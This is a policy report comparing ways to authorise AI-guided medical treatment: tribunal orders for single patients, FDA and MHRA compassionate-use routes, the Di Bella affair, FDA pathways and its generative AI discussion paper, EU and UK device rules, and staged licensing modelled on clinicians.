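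Under the Mental Health Tribunal's *Practice Note 2* (2023), the application should include a full history of earlier treatments, with doses, durations and responses, and a report from an independent psychiatrist who is a leading expert in the disorder and has examined the patient. A similar rule for AI could require a report from an independent specialist in testing medical software, since an expert in the disease might not be able to judge the company's data.

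After the operation, a psychiatrist must report the results to the state's chief psychiatrist within 3 months and again after 9 to 12 months. According to the Victorian Department of Health's *Neurosurgery for mental illness*, the chief psychiatrist monitors these outcomes, collects data on how well the treatment works and can ask for more information. This lets the state learn from cases that the tribunal decided separately.

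Victoria's approach might suit an implant that stimulates the brain to treat depression, with an AI system adjusting the current. The patient would have time to think and could say whether the risk was worth taking. The approach would be useless for an unconscious patient in intensive care, who could not give the required consent.

### Access to an unapproved device for one patient

Regulators also authorise individual cases. In the United States, a doctor can seek permission to use a medical device that the FDA has not approved or cleared, which could include AI software that counts as a device. The FDA's *Expanded Access for Medical Devices* calls this "compassionate use". It works roughly as follows:

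1. The treating physician concludes that the patient has a serious or life-threatening condition, that no comparable or satisfactory alternative exists and that the potential benefit justifies the risks.
2. The manufacturer agrees to supply the device. The FDA cannot force it to.
3. A physician who is not involved in the patient's care makes an independent assessment.
4. The chair of an institutional review board (IRB) agrees to the use. The hospital also gives clearance if its policies require it.
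5. The physician prepares a consent form for the patient or a legal representative.
6. If the device is already in an authorised clinical study, the study's sponsor sends the request to the FDA. Otherwise, the physician or the manufacturer can send it.
7. The FDA approves the request, approves it with conditions or refuses it. The physician may not treat the patient before then.
8. The physician monitors the patient on a schedule that reflects how little anyone knows about the device.
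9. Whoever made the request sends the FDA a report on the outcome within 45 days of the device's use and tells the IRB about any problems as soon as possible.

The order can vary a little, because some IRBs wait for the FDA to approve a request before approving it themselves. When no study of the device is under way, the FDA also asks whether the use would interfere with a trial that could support marketing approval. This gives some protection to future patients, who need the trial to finish.

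In an emergency, a physician may use the device without prior FDA approval if the patient's life is in danger, no generally acceptable alternative exists and there is no time to ask. The physician should still follow as many of the protections as possible, and the FDA expects a report within five days.

These steps would need some changes to work well for AI. An uninvolved physician can confirm that a patient has run out of options, but may know nothing about how the software behaves on patients of that kind. The company may also update the device remotely after approval, so an approval for one patient should specify the software version.

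The United Kingdom has a shorter procedure, run by the MHRA, its regulator of medicines and medical devices. *Exceptional use of non-UKCA marked medical devices* (2020) describes how a manufacturer can supply a single named patient with a device that does not comply with UK rules and so lacks a UKCA mark. The manufacturer applies with the support of the patient's clinician, and both complete forms. They must show that no marked device is available for the treatment and that the unmarked one would significantly reduce death or illness compared with compliant treatment. Each patient normally needs a separate application, and the MHRA usually decides within 48 hours.

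The MHRA's published criteria do not require an uninvolved doctor or an ethics committee, so they provide less independent scrutiny than the American ones. But they require more proof of benefit. The MHRA requires a significant reduction in death or illness, which might be hard to show for a new AI system with no completed trials, whereas the FDA requires only that the potential benefit justify the risk.

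The MHRA imposes stricter conditions when a manufacturer wants to supply a non-compliant device more widely. Its *Exceptional Use Authorisation* lasts for a limited time, and the agency publishes the expiry date. The manufacturer must report every month on supply, complaints, adverse events and its progress towards full compliance. Such reports would also be useful when a device is used for a single patient, especially if the software runs for months.

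### The Di Bella affair

In Italy in the late 1990s, some judges ordered health authorities to supply a cancer treatment before anyone had properly tested it. Luigi Di Bella, a physician in Modena, gave his patients melatonin, bromocriptine, a retinoid solution and either the hormone somatostatin or its synthetic version, octreotide, sometimes with low doses of chemotherapy. Somatostatin was expensive, and patients wanted the public health service to pay for it.

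In December 1997, a magistrate in Maglie, in south-east Italy, ordered the local health authority to provide the drug. Other patients went to court, and judges in different places reached different conclusions. Parliament approved clinical trials in 1998 in response to public demand (Sanz Rubiales, 2023, *Di Bella*). That May, with the trials under way, the Constitutional Court ruled that the health service had to cover the drugs for patients who had one of the cancers in the trials and could not afford them.

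The Italian Study Group for the Di Bella Multitherapy Trials, in *Evaluation of an unconventional cancer treatment (the Di Bella multitherapy)*, describes 11 separate trials at 26 cancer hospitals. Doctors enrolled 386 patients with eight types of advanced cancer between March and July 1998 and followed them until the end of October. The trials tested whether tumours shrank often enough to justify a larger, controlled trial.

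The study group found no complete remissions. Three patients had a partial remission: one of 32 with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, one of 33 with breast cancer and one of 29 with pancreatic cancer. By the second examination, the disease had progressed in 199 patients and 97 had died.

None of the trials had a control group, so they could not show whether the treatment lengthened or shortened life. But advanced tumours rarely shrink on their own, and only three partial responses among 386 patients were good evidence that the treatment did not work. An observational study of another 769 patients supported this conclusion. According to Sanz Rubiales, some doctors kept using the treatment anyway and published apparently promising results.

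Each Italian judge may have had an understandable reason to help a dying patient who had few other options, but together their orders added to the pressure for public funding of a treatment that did not work. It took trials with fixed procedures to show that the treatment was ineffective, because nobody was collecting comparable results from the individual cases.

In the English case, Butler-Sloss decided whether willing doctors could lawfully treat two patients, after hearing from a specialist with serious doubts, and the hospital remained free to refuse. The Italian judges instead required a public authority to provide the drugs. If a tribunal permits an AI-guided protocol, a hospital can still decline because it lacks the staff or equipment to use the system safely, but not if the tribunal orders the hospital to use it. Supporters of case-by-case authorisation can avoid much of the Di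 Bella problem by letting tribunals permit treatment but not order it, and by requiring a report on every patient.

### Delay, expertise and unequal access

One objection is that hearings take too long. Victoria's limit of 30 business days is about six weeks, roughly the interval between NCAT's hearings on clinical trials. The FDA takes 15 days on average to review a compassionate use request, though it has sometimes answered in one day. Even the MHRA's 48 hours would be too slow for a patient with sepsis. An exception for emergencies solves part of this problem but leaves the most urgent decisions without prior review.

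A tribunal also could not review each step of a protocol that adjusts treatment several times a day. It would have to authorise the protocol for the patient and set limits on what the system could do. The number of patients is a harder problem, because a panel that heard four cases a day on 220 days a year would decide 880 cases a year, and a popular prescribing system might be used for that many patients in a day. Authorising individual cases can therefore only work for unusual ones.

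A hearing does not guarantee real scrutiny either. The FDA was approving about 99% of compassionate use requests for devices, according to FDAnews' *FDA Beefs Up Expanded Access for Medical Devices* (2016). Doctors, manufacturers and ethics committees may have already stopped the bad requests, or the FDA may have found it hard to refuse patients with no other options. The approval rate alone does not show which explanation is right, just as a low override rate does not show whether clinicians are checking AI recommendations.

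Critics can also doubt that a panel of lawyers, doctors and lay people would understand the software. In Simms, questioning the scientist exposed an error that several specialists had made, so a judge does not need to be a neurologist to improve the evidence. But the court depended on the one person who fully understood the data, and he happened to be modest about his results. In an AI case, that person would often work for the company that wanted to supply the system. A panel would need an independent expert with access to the test results, including those for patients on whom the system did badly. There may be few such experts, and someone would have to pay them.

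Access is likely to be unequal, too. The families in Simms had senior lawyers and knew a lot about the disease. Jonathan's father told the court that if he lost, he would search the world for treatment, including in Japan. Patients without such determined relatives may never reach a tribunal. Others will fail because a manufacturer refuses to supply the device or a hospital refuses to use it. In Italy, the outcome could depend on which judge heard the case.

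Some of these barriers are easier to reduce than others. NCAT tries to hold hearings near rural patients, and a separate representative can speak for a patient whose family cannot. Public funding for lawyers and experts would help more. A tribunal could also let hospitals apply, so that a patient's chance of treatment did not depend on the family. None of these measures would make a reluctant company supply its software.

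Butler-Sloss gave great weight to the parents' views and to the distress that a refusal would cause them. That was humane, and these parents understood the risks. But a panel that gives too much weight to relatives' hopes could approve a treatment mainly because it would be painful to say no, even though the patient would bear the side effects.

### What an order for one patient might contain

A hypothetical man of 38 has had several seizures a day since an inflammation of the brain. He lacks the capacity to consent to treatment, and surgeons have ruled out an operation. He takes two approved epilepsy drugs, levetiracetam and lacosamide, but his neurologist has not found doses that control the seizures. An AI system can analyse a continuous recording of his brain activity and adjust both doses every day. No regulator has authorised the system. In its developer's only study, 60 patients had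 fewer seizures with the system than before.

The panel would find it hardest to decide whether he needs the system at all. His neurologist could look at the same recording and change the doses herself. Under the New South Wales test, the treatment must be the only or most appropriate one, so the panel would need some reason to expect the system to do better than she could. The study is little help, because patients often enter a study when their seizures are at their worst and might have improved anyway. The neurologist might still persuade the panel if she had already spent weeks adjusting the doses without success.

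The hospital, the company and the device regulator should all have agreed to the treatment before the hearing, to avoid the impasse in Simms. The order might then contain these terms, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Patient | The order covers this man only. If he regains capacity, it ends and he decides. |
| Software | The hospital may use version 4.2 with the settings recorded at the hearing. The company may not update it during treatment. |
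| Permitted actions | The system may change the doses of levetiracetam and lacosamide once a day. It may not start, replace or withdraw a drug. |
| Dose limits | Levetiracetam must stay between 1,000 and 3,000 mg a day and change by no more than 500 mg at a time. Lacosamide must stay between 200 and 400 mg a day and change by no more than 50 mg at a time. |
| Responsible clinician | The named neurologist, or a named deputy, reviews every change within 12 hours and can overrule the system or switch it off. |
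| Stopping rule | The clinician switches the system off if a seizure lasts more than five minutes, a heart tracing shows new heart block, the kidney filtration rate falls below 80 or the brain recording fails for two hours. She also switches it off if daily seizures have not fallen by a quarter after 14 days. |
| Reports | The neurologist reports to the tribunal and the regulator within 45 days of the first dose and again at three months. She reports any serious harm within 24 hours. |
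| Expiry | Permission ends 28 days after the first dose. Continuing requires a new hearing. |
| Other patients | The order permits no use of the system on anyone else. |

The drugs must continue when the system is stopped, because sudden withdrawal could bring on more seizures. The order should therefore include fixed doses for the staff to use when they switch the system off. The order sets heart and kidney limits because lacosamide can disturb the heart's rhythm and the kidneys clear levetiracetam from the body. An order for other drugs would need different limits.

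Fixing the version creates a practical problem if the company discovers a dangerous fault during the 28 days. The company should tell the neurologist immediately, and she should return the patient to the fixed doses while the tribunal considers whether to permit a corrected version. A system that keeps learning from each patient would be harder to fit into such an order, because the version the panel examined would no longer exist after the first day.

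The 14-day rule limits how long the man receives a treatment that does not seem to help. It does not establish that the system works, because seizure counts can fall by a quarter by chance. An N-of-1 trial, which would alternate periods of the system's dosing with periods of the neurologist's, could better show whether the system works for him.

If another family asked for the same system the next month, they would need their own hearing, as M did after Simms. The new panel could reuse the order's wording and read the neurologist's reports, but it would still have to set new dose limits for a patient such as a 70-year-old woman with failing kidneys.

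## The view that a regulator should authorise the system for a defined use

On this view, a national regulator should examine an AI-guided protocol once and then give it general authorisation, so that the next family to ask for it would not need another hearing. A clinician might still decide whether the system suits a particular patient, but would not have to establish whether it works.

### The case for a regulator

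A regulator can keep a product off the market until the manufacturer hands over the study plan, the results for each group of patients and the cases in which the system failed. It can also inspect the company's records. A hospital can ask for the same things before it signs a contract, but the company can refuse and sell to a hospital that asks for less. In the epilepsy example, the panel had to rely on one study of 60 patients from the system's developer.

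A regulator also sets one standard for all patients. If each hospital judged systems for itself, a patient's protection would depend on which hospital treated them. A university hospital may have statisticians who can find the flaws in a company's study, while a rural hospital with 25 beds probably has none.

When a product turns out to be dangerous, a regulator can remove it everywhere. The FDA can order a company to stop distributing a device that is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm, although companies usually recall such devices themselves. A tribunal can revoke only its own orders, and a doctor's decision to stop using the system affects only their own patients.

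This power matters more when harms are rare. Suppose a prescribing system seriously harms one patient in 2,000. A hospital that uses it on 300 patients a year has an 86% chance of seeing no such harm in a year, so its doctors could honestly report excellent results. Across the country, the system would seriously harm about 50 of every 100,000 patients, and a regulator that heard about most of these cases could notice what they had in common.

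A national authorisation has limits even when the regulator does its job well. Software that performs well overall may do badly at one hospital because the patients there are older or the laboratory reports results in different units. Clinicians in the United States can also generally use a legally sold device outside its intended use, much as they can prescribe drugs off-label. The regulator can reduce such use by requiring the company to build restrictions into the software, for example so that it cannot calculate a dose for a child. Some AI never goes through FDA review because of the exemption for decision-support software.

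### Three American routes to market

The FDA classifies devices by risk as Class I (low), Class II (moderate) or Class III (high). Most Class I devices need no application. Companies with riskier devices normally use one of three routes, which require quite different evidence.

The most common route is the 510(k), named after a section of US law. The company compares its device with a "predicate", a similar device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. Laboratory tests and results on stored patient data are often enough, without a new clinical trial. The weakness of this route is that small differences between each device and its predicate can add up, so later devices may have little in common with the first.

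The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The company must show that the general rules for devices, usually with some special requirements for that type of device, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Other companies can then use the device as a predicate, so the FDA's first decision affects how much evidence they will need.

Most Class III devices go through premarket approval. The company has to show directly that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials, instead of relying on its similarity to another product.

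At least one system that uses a large language model has received 510(k) clearance. The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The model handles the conversation, but a fixed protocol determines the care and a clinician supervises. This division of roles may be why the Congressional Research Service found no generative AI among the devices authorised by June 2026.

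### Permission to update

A company normally has to submit a new application if it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for developers of AI software, who may want to improve it every few months. To avoid repeated applications, a company can include a predetermined change control plan in its original one. In the plan, the company lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and states what result a new version must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The FDA began accepting such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

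Suppose a program recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Its plan might let the company retrain the program every three months on new patients' results. Before releasing a new version, the company would have to test it on 5,000 stored cases that the developers had never seen. The recommended dose would have to come within 10% of the correct one at least 85% of the time, both across all cases and among patients over 75. If the new version reached only 83% on either measure, the company would have to keep selling the old one. To offer the program for children, the company would have to submit a new application.

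The tribunal's order in the epilepsy example allowed no updates. A change control plan is more practical for a product with thousands of users, but it works only for changes the company can foresee and test.

### Why the FDA is considering a different approach for generative AI

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on 18 August 2026, is a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is not guidance or policy. The agency says it is neither proposing to change how it regulates these devices nor telling companies what evidence to submit.

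The paper starts from the difficulty of testing generative systems. A program that looks for bleeding on a head scan takes one kind of input and gives one of two answers, so a company can run it on 1,000 scans and count the mistakes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that generative systems accept open-ended inputs, produce variable outputs, perform several tasks and change over time. Even a system that asked only 30 yes-or-no questions would face more than a billion possible sets of answers. No company could test them all, and patients also forget things, contradict themselves and describe the same pain in different words.

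The FDA is therefore considering a "competency-based" approach that borrows from how medicine assesses doctors. Doctors sit exams and then practise under supervision, rather than being tested on every case they might meet. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* compares the FDA's first stage, benchmarking, to board exams and its second, clinical confirmation, to supervised practice.

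The comparison is imperfect because a good exam result is weaker evidence about untested tasks for an AI system than for a doctor. Examiners have long experience of how doctors' abilities go together, and a doctor who can explain kidney failure can almost certainly read a drug chart. An AI system might explain kidney failure very well and still make strange mistakes when reading the chart.

### The two axes of risk

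The FDA suggests judging the risk of each function of a device on two axes. One concerns what the function does and how independently it does it:

1. It gives information without directing anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
2. It directs someone towards an action, for example by urging a patient to go to an emergency department.
3. It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
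4. It takes an action with full autonomy.

The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice on whether to seek emergency care for chest pain or how to adjust long-acting insulin ranks high, even though the software only provides information.

Two of the FDA's examples, which Innolitics describes, show how a system's position on the two axes can differ. One system prescribes antibiotics to patients with confirmed strep throat, and another starts the orders for giving a clot-dissolving drug to a patient with a stroke. Both act by themselves, so they are at the autonomous end of the first axis. The stroke system is much higher on the second because some strokes come from bleeding, and a clot-dissolving drug could then kill the patient. A wrong antibiotic usually does less harm, although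 an allergic reaction can be fatal. If a neurologist had to approve the stroke orders, the system would be less autonomous, but the consequences of a wrong order would be just as severe.

Several details affect how a system is classified. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not make it less directive. The FDA would look at whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end with an instruction. It would also count both missed and unnecessary referrals, since a system that sends everyone to hospital causes harm too. According to the law firm WSGR, the same output may carry more risk when it goes to a patient or a generalist than to a specialist.

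Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the axes to the usual method of managing device risk, which considers the probability of harm and its severity. As a system becomes more independent, fewer people can catch its errors, so harm becomes more likely. But independence is only a rough guide to probability. An accurate autonomous system could harm fewer patients than an inaccurate system whose advice busy doctors tend to accept. The axes can help a regulator decide how much evidence to demand, but they cannot show how often a system makes mistakes.

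Covington points out that the FDA's framework does not explain which generative AI functions count as devices, how much evidence the agency would want at each position on the axes, or how those positions relate to Classes I to III. A company could place its product correctly on the axes and still not know whether it needed a clinical trial.

### Benchmarking

Benchmarking means running the device through large numbers of standard tests without involving its use in care. The FDA describes ten kinds of test, which a company would choose from according to the device's use and risk:

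| Area | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Whether the device recognises emergencies and refers them, stays within its intended use when someone tries to trick it, and admits uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering and analysing information, calculations such as doses for patients with kidney disease, and communication |
| Generalisability | Whether results hold up when the tester repeats or rephrases a question, and across groups of patients |
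| Agents | Planning, noticing when another piece of software has returned an error, and stopping for a human check before an irreversible action |

Some of these tests would penalise too much caution as well as too little. For example, a device that refused to answer half of all ordinary questions would fail the test of staying within its intended use.

The FDA wants to evaluate the finished device that users will see. Many devices will run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that another company has developed. Instructions, search tools, safety filters and screen design can all change how the model behaves. A model that passes a medical exam might still give bad advice inside an app that gives it an out-of-date list of drugs.

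Companies would have to fix the tests, scoring rules, expert judges and pass marks in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). This makes it harder to pick a flattering measure after seeing the results. The FDA would expect the judges, including any language model used as a judge, to be independent of both the device company and the developer of the model it uses. An AI judge can score thousands of answers cheaply, but it may miss the device's errors if the two learned from similar data, so human experts would need to check a sample of its scores.

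The questions in a public test may have been in a model's training data, and once every model scores near the maximum, the test no longer distinguishes between them. The FDA asks whether qualified outside organisations could keep hidden sets of test cases. That would also answer one objection to relying on regulators, that they mostly judge products on tests the manufacturer has run.

### Clinical confirmation

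A device that does well on benchmarks may still fail with real patients in a clinic. The FDA lists five ways to check for this, in increasing order of rigour and patient exposure to the device. The table applies them to the system that prescribes antibiotics for strep throat.

| Form of confirmation | How it might work for the strep system | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The system makes decisions from the records of past patients | Answers to questions that the original doctor never asked |
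| Shadow deployment | The system runs during real visits, but nobody treating the patient sees its output | How patients and staff respond to its decisions |
| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors describe symptoms, and some mention a penicillin allergy only if asked | The behaviour of people who are ill and worried |
| Clinician adjudication | Doctors judge the system's decisions in real cases, sometimes without knowing who made them | What later happened to the patients, unless someone follows them up |
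| Prospective study | The system treats patients under a study plan, sometimes in a randomised trial | Rare harms, unless the study is very large |

The first two forms are inexpensive and safe, but they suit conversational systems less well than image-reading software. A scan is the same whoever reads it, whereas each question in a conversation affects what the patient says next, and a system working from old records cannot ask the patient anything.

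The FDA does not think every device needs a prospective study. It also has not settled what a system should have to match. WSGR lists several possible comparators, including a consensus of qualified clinicians, the performance of clinicians in ordinary practice, and the care patients would get without the device. The choice could decide whether a device passes. A system slightly worse than the average family doctor might fail against a panel of experts but still help people who would otherwise wait three weeks for an appointment.

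### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept greater uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitors the device more closely afterwards. The FDA describes three kinds of monitoring. Companies could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after important changes. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations and decisions. Companies could also watch for declining performance as the patients, data or underlying model change.

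Innolitics argues for this trade because a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use and can find failures nobody predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy that earns money by helping companies build and test such devices, and it proposed the same trade to an FDA committee in 2024. Its point about early studies is still sound, because a study of 300 patients has a 74% chance of missing a fault that harms one patient in 1,000.

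But monitoring can miss the same fault. Suppose the strep system treats 2,000 patients a day, and independent doctors review 200 randomly chosen cases each month. The fault would harm about 60 patients a month, yet each month's sample would have an 82% chance of including none of them. Over a year, the reviewers would have a 91% chance of seeing at least one case, but by then the system would have harmed about 730 people. The chance would be lower if reviewers sometimes failed to recognise the harm from the record. Larger samples and reports from patients would reveal the fault sooner. Repeating the original benchmarks might never reveal it, because the system has already passed them.

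The trade therefore seems more reasonable for the strep system than for the stroke system. If the strep system picks a less suitable antibiotic, a doctor can often correct the mistake, but better monitoring later can't help a patient who has died after receiving the wrong stroke drug. Monitoring protects patients only if someone is willing to act on a bad result, and acting becomes harder once hospitals depend on the product.

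The FDA suggested a similar exchange in its guidance on weighing the benefits and risks of new devices, but Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to make it in practice.

### Foundation models and agents

Device companies do not fully control products that run on someone else's model, because the developer may update the model without asking them, which could change the advice patients receive. The FDA asks how a device company should detect and respond to such changes. A contract could require the developer to give advance notice, or the company could keep using one version of the model. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering a range of controls for updates, from a note in the company's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect.

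The agency also raises the idea of a voluntary "master file", in which a model developer would give the FDA confidential information about its model, such as where the training data came from, how the model fails in health care and whether the developer promises to announce updates. With the developer's permission, device companies could refer to the file in their applications. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this information, though some might do so to attract device companies as customers.

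Agents, which carry out several steps by themselves, leave fewer opportunities for a person to intervene. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the risk is greater when an agent controls another medical device. For example, an agent that misread a glucose record could instruct an insulin pump to give the wrong dose before anyone had checked the reading. The FDA asks whether agents need extra testing and oversight, but proposes no separate framework for them.

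### What people told the FDA

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026. It received more than 500, and their advice varied widely, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) sets out the business position in detail. The Chamber is a business federation whose members include device manufacturers, developers of foundation models and health systems. It supports using the two axes to manage risk and decide how much evidence a company needs, but it does not want them to become, in effect, a new classification system. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples because companies might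 otherwise describe similar products differently. It also worries that a small difference in description could lead to a much heavier burden, and that companies would then design products around the boundaries.

These requests are reasonable, and clear criteria would help the FDA's reviewers as well as companies. The Chamber also objects to treating software for patients as automatically riskier, which is more debatable. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. The first is clearly safer, but the second is risky partly because most patients cannot tell whether the recommendation is wrong.

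The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency". It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering the relevant information or recognising when to refer a patient, because a general label might suggest that the software has human-like ability. Testing specific tasks would also avoid some of the problems of comparing software to doctors.

Hospitals want more attention paid to how AI devices perform after installation. In an FDA consultation on the devices' performance in real use, the American Hospital Association argued that the existing routes to market left gaps in monitoring, according to 24x7 Magazine's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It later sent the FDA recommendations on regulating medical devices that use generative AI, as AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026)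 reports.

Patients, medical groups and device companies also disagreed in that earlier consultation, which drew more than 100 comments. Healthcare Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after devices are sold, while medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting. Device companies wanted no requirements beyond the FDA's existing rules. Those comments did not address the 2026 paper, but they suggest the FDA will struggle to find anyone who wants to do the extra monitoring.

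Doctors and manufacturers have also disagreed about whether the existing regulatory routes are adequate. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device companies, thought the FDA already had sufficient powers before and after sale, while the American College of Radiology thought the agency needed to update its routes for generative AI.

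### Pass marks and legal powers

Lenz criticises the paper for not explaining where a device's pass marks should come from. A company that makes a glucose meter can specify in advance how close each reading must be to a laboratory result. This is much harder for a system that words its answer differently every time. The company could require a panel of doctors to find 95% of answers acceptable, but someone still has to justify 95% and decide whether a dangerous answer counts the same as a vague one. Lenz thinks the FDA should have addressed this before discussing risk and testing. She is probably right, since a regulator cannot use a benchmark to decide whether to authorise a system unless the pass mark is justified.

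The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what it describes. Lenz thinks the testing before sale would fit within existing processes but the monitoring might need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that the approach would almost certainly require changes to the law. This matters most for the proposed trade, because if the FDA accepted weaker evidence before sale and then could not enforce the monitoring, patients would have less protection than they do now.

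Congress may give the FDA some new powers. Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health committee, has released a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act, with comments due by 1 December. It would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis and would specify which AI products the agency oversees, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*.

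The FDA's next step is likely to be guidance. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that Rick Abramson, who directs the agency's digital health centre, has said the goal is "formal policy guidance". Covington warns that the guidance could take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

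### The European Union

In the European Union, a company applies to a notified body rather than to a single agency that authorises most devices, like the FDA. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. It examines the company's clinical evidence, technical documents and quality system. If it issues a certificate, the company can put a CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU. National authorities monitor the market and can restrict or withdraw unsafe devices.

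The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation already considers both the consequences of a system's errors and its independence. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in Class IIa or above, so a notified body must assess it. It is in Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Closed-loop treatment devices, whose diagnosis largely determines what they do to the patient, are also in Class III.

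For AI devices that need a notified body, the AI Act's high-risk requirements will cover data quality, record-keeping, accuracy, robustness and, under Article 14, human oversight. Companies are meant to go through one combined assessment. For systems that continue to learn, the Act allows changes that the company specified at the first assessment without requiring another assessment, much like an American change control plan.

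These requirements were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed this to 2 August 2028. Until then, device law provides most of the protection.

In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed a revision of device law under which the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices. The Commission could add similar requirements to the device rules later. The proposal would also change how the EU classifies software, which could put some products in lower classes. Companies would have fewer overlapping rules to follow, but patients could lose some protection for a time if the AI requirements ended before the Commission wrote replacements. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree before the revision becomes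 law.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses device regulations from 2002. Much medical software falls into the lowest risk class, where manufacturers can declare their own products compliant. Riskier devices need a certificate from an outside body. The MHRA oversees the system and can act against unsafe products but, unlike the FDA, it does not normally review each device before sale.

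The MHRA set up the AI Airlock in 2024 to find out where these rules fail for AI. Companies test products in a controlled setting with the regulator and health service experts, and together they work out what evidence would be convincing. Taking part does not authorise a product. Early projects looked at how to detect invented statements in generated text, explain a system's output to clinicians and monitor performance after sale.

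The National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare has the wider task of advising the MHRA on a new set of rules. The government launched it in September 2025, and it asked the public for evidence that December. Its recommendations were due in 2026. The commission cannot authorise products either, so a company with an AI-guided protocol still needs a UKCA mark or a CE mark. Great Britain continues to accept the CE mark, so a company can market its product there with a certificate from a notified body in, for example, Germany.

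## The view that the system should gain independence in supervised stages

A regulator that authorises a system for general use has to rely mainly on evidence gathered before launch. Supporters of staged release would spread the decision over months or years, and clinicians would reduce their checks only when the system's results were good enough.

### The case for stages

The main argument for staged release is the comparison with medical training in the FDA's discussion paper. Doctors also start work without having been tested on every case. In an American residency programme, a supervisor may be in the room, be available by telephone, or review the care afterwards. A resident who handles simple cases well gets harder ones and less supervision. Supporters think it would be odd to demand more complete proof from software than from doctors.

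Supervised use also produces evidence that is hard to get otherwise. Real patients leave things out, misunderstand questions and send blurred photographs. While a doctor checks each decision in advance, the company can discover many of these problems before they harm anyone. The objection that doctors will approve recommendations without reading them is weaker here, because doctors can stay attentive more easily for a few hundred cases than for a whole career.

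Software has some advantages over a resident. A company can log every step the software takes, rerun it on the same thousand cases after each change, and restore an earlier version if the new one is worse.

An update can change software overnight, whereas a medical resident who is competent in June will be much the same doctor in July. Software can also treat far more patients than a resident can. Once it has passed its last checkpoint, it could go from ten patients a day to thousands, so any fault the supervisors missed would quickly affect many patients. A careful scheme would therefore cap the number of patients at each stage and send the system back a stage after a major update.

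### Licensing AI like a clinician

Dr Eric Bressman compared the Utah pilot to giving a medical licence to something that is not human, but he supports licensing AI. He and others proposed it in 2025. He has since argued in *Health Affairs* that AI needs a licensure framework, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

A licence modelled on a doctor's would require the system to pass an examination, practise under supervision for a period and requalify from time to time. It would also define what work the system may do. A state might, for example, license a system to renew blood pressure drugs for adults and withdraw the licence if its results got worse. Licensing could work better than device law for a system that does many related tasks, because device law starts from a product with a stated use.

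Discipline would be harder to copy, because suspending software affects only the company that sells it. A licensing board would also need staff who could inspect software, and it would have to decide whether version 4's licence would also cover version 5.

A 2022 article in the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences* based its argument on the regulation of nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training. In some American states, they can diagnose and prescribe only under an arrangement with a physician, often with a written protocol that specifies what they may treat and when they must refer patients. Some states relax this requirement as nurse practitioners gain experience. Connecticut, for example, lets them work independently after at least three years and 2,000 hours of collaboration with a physician.

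In one respect, AI is more like a nurse working under a protocol than like a doctor, because the protocol limits the work from the start. But a nurse can often tell when a patient does not fit the protocol, even in a case nobody foresaw when writing it, while software may carry on as if the patient did fit.

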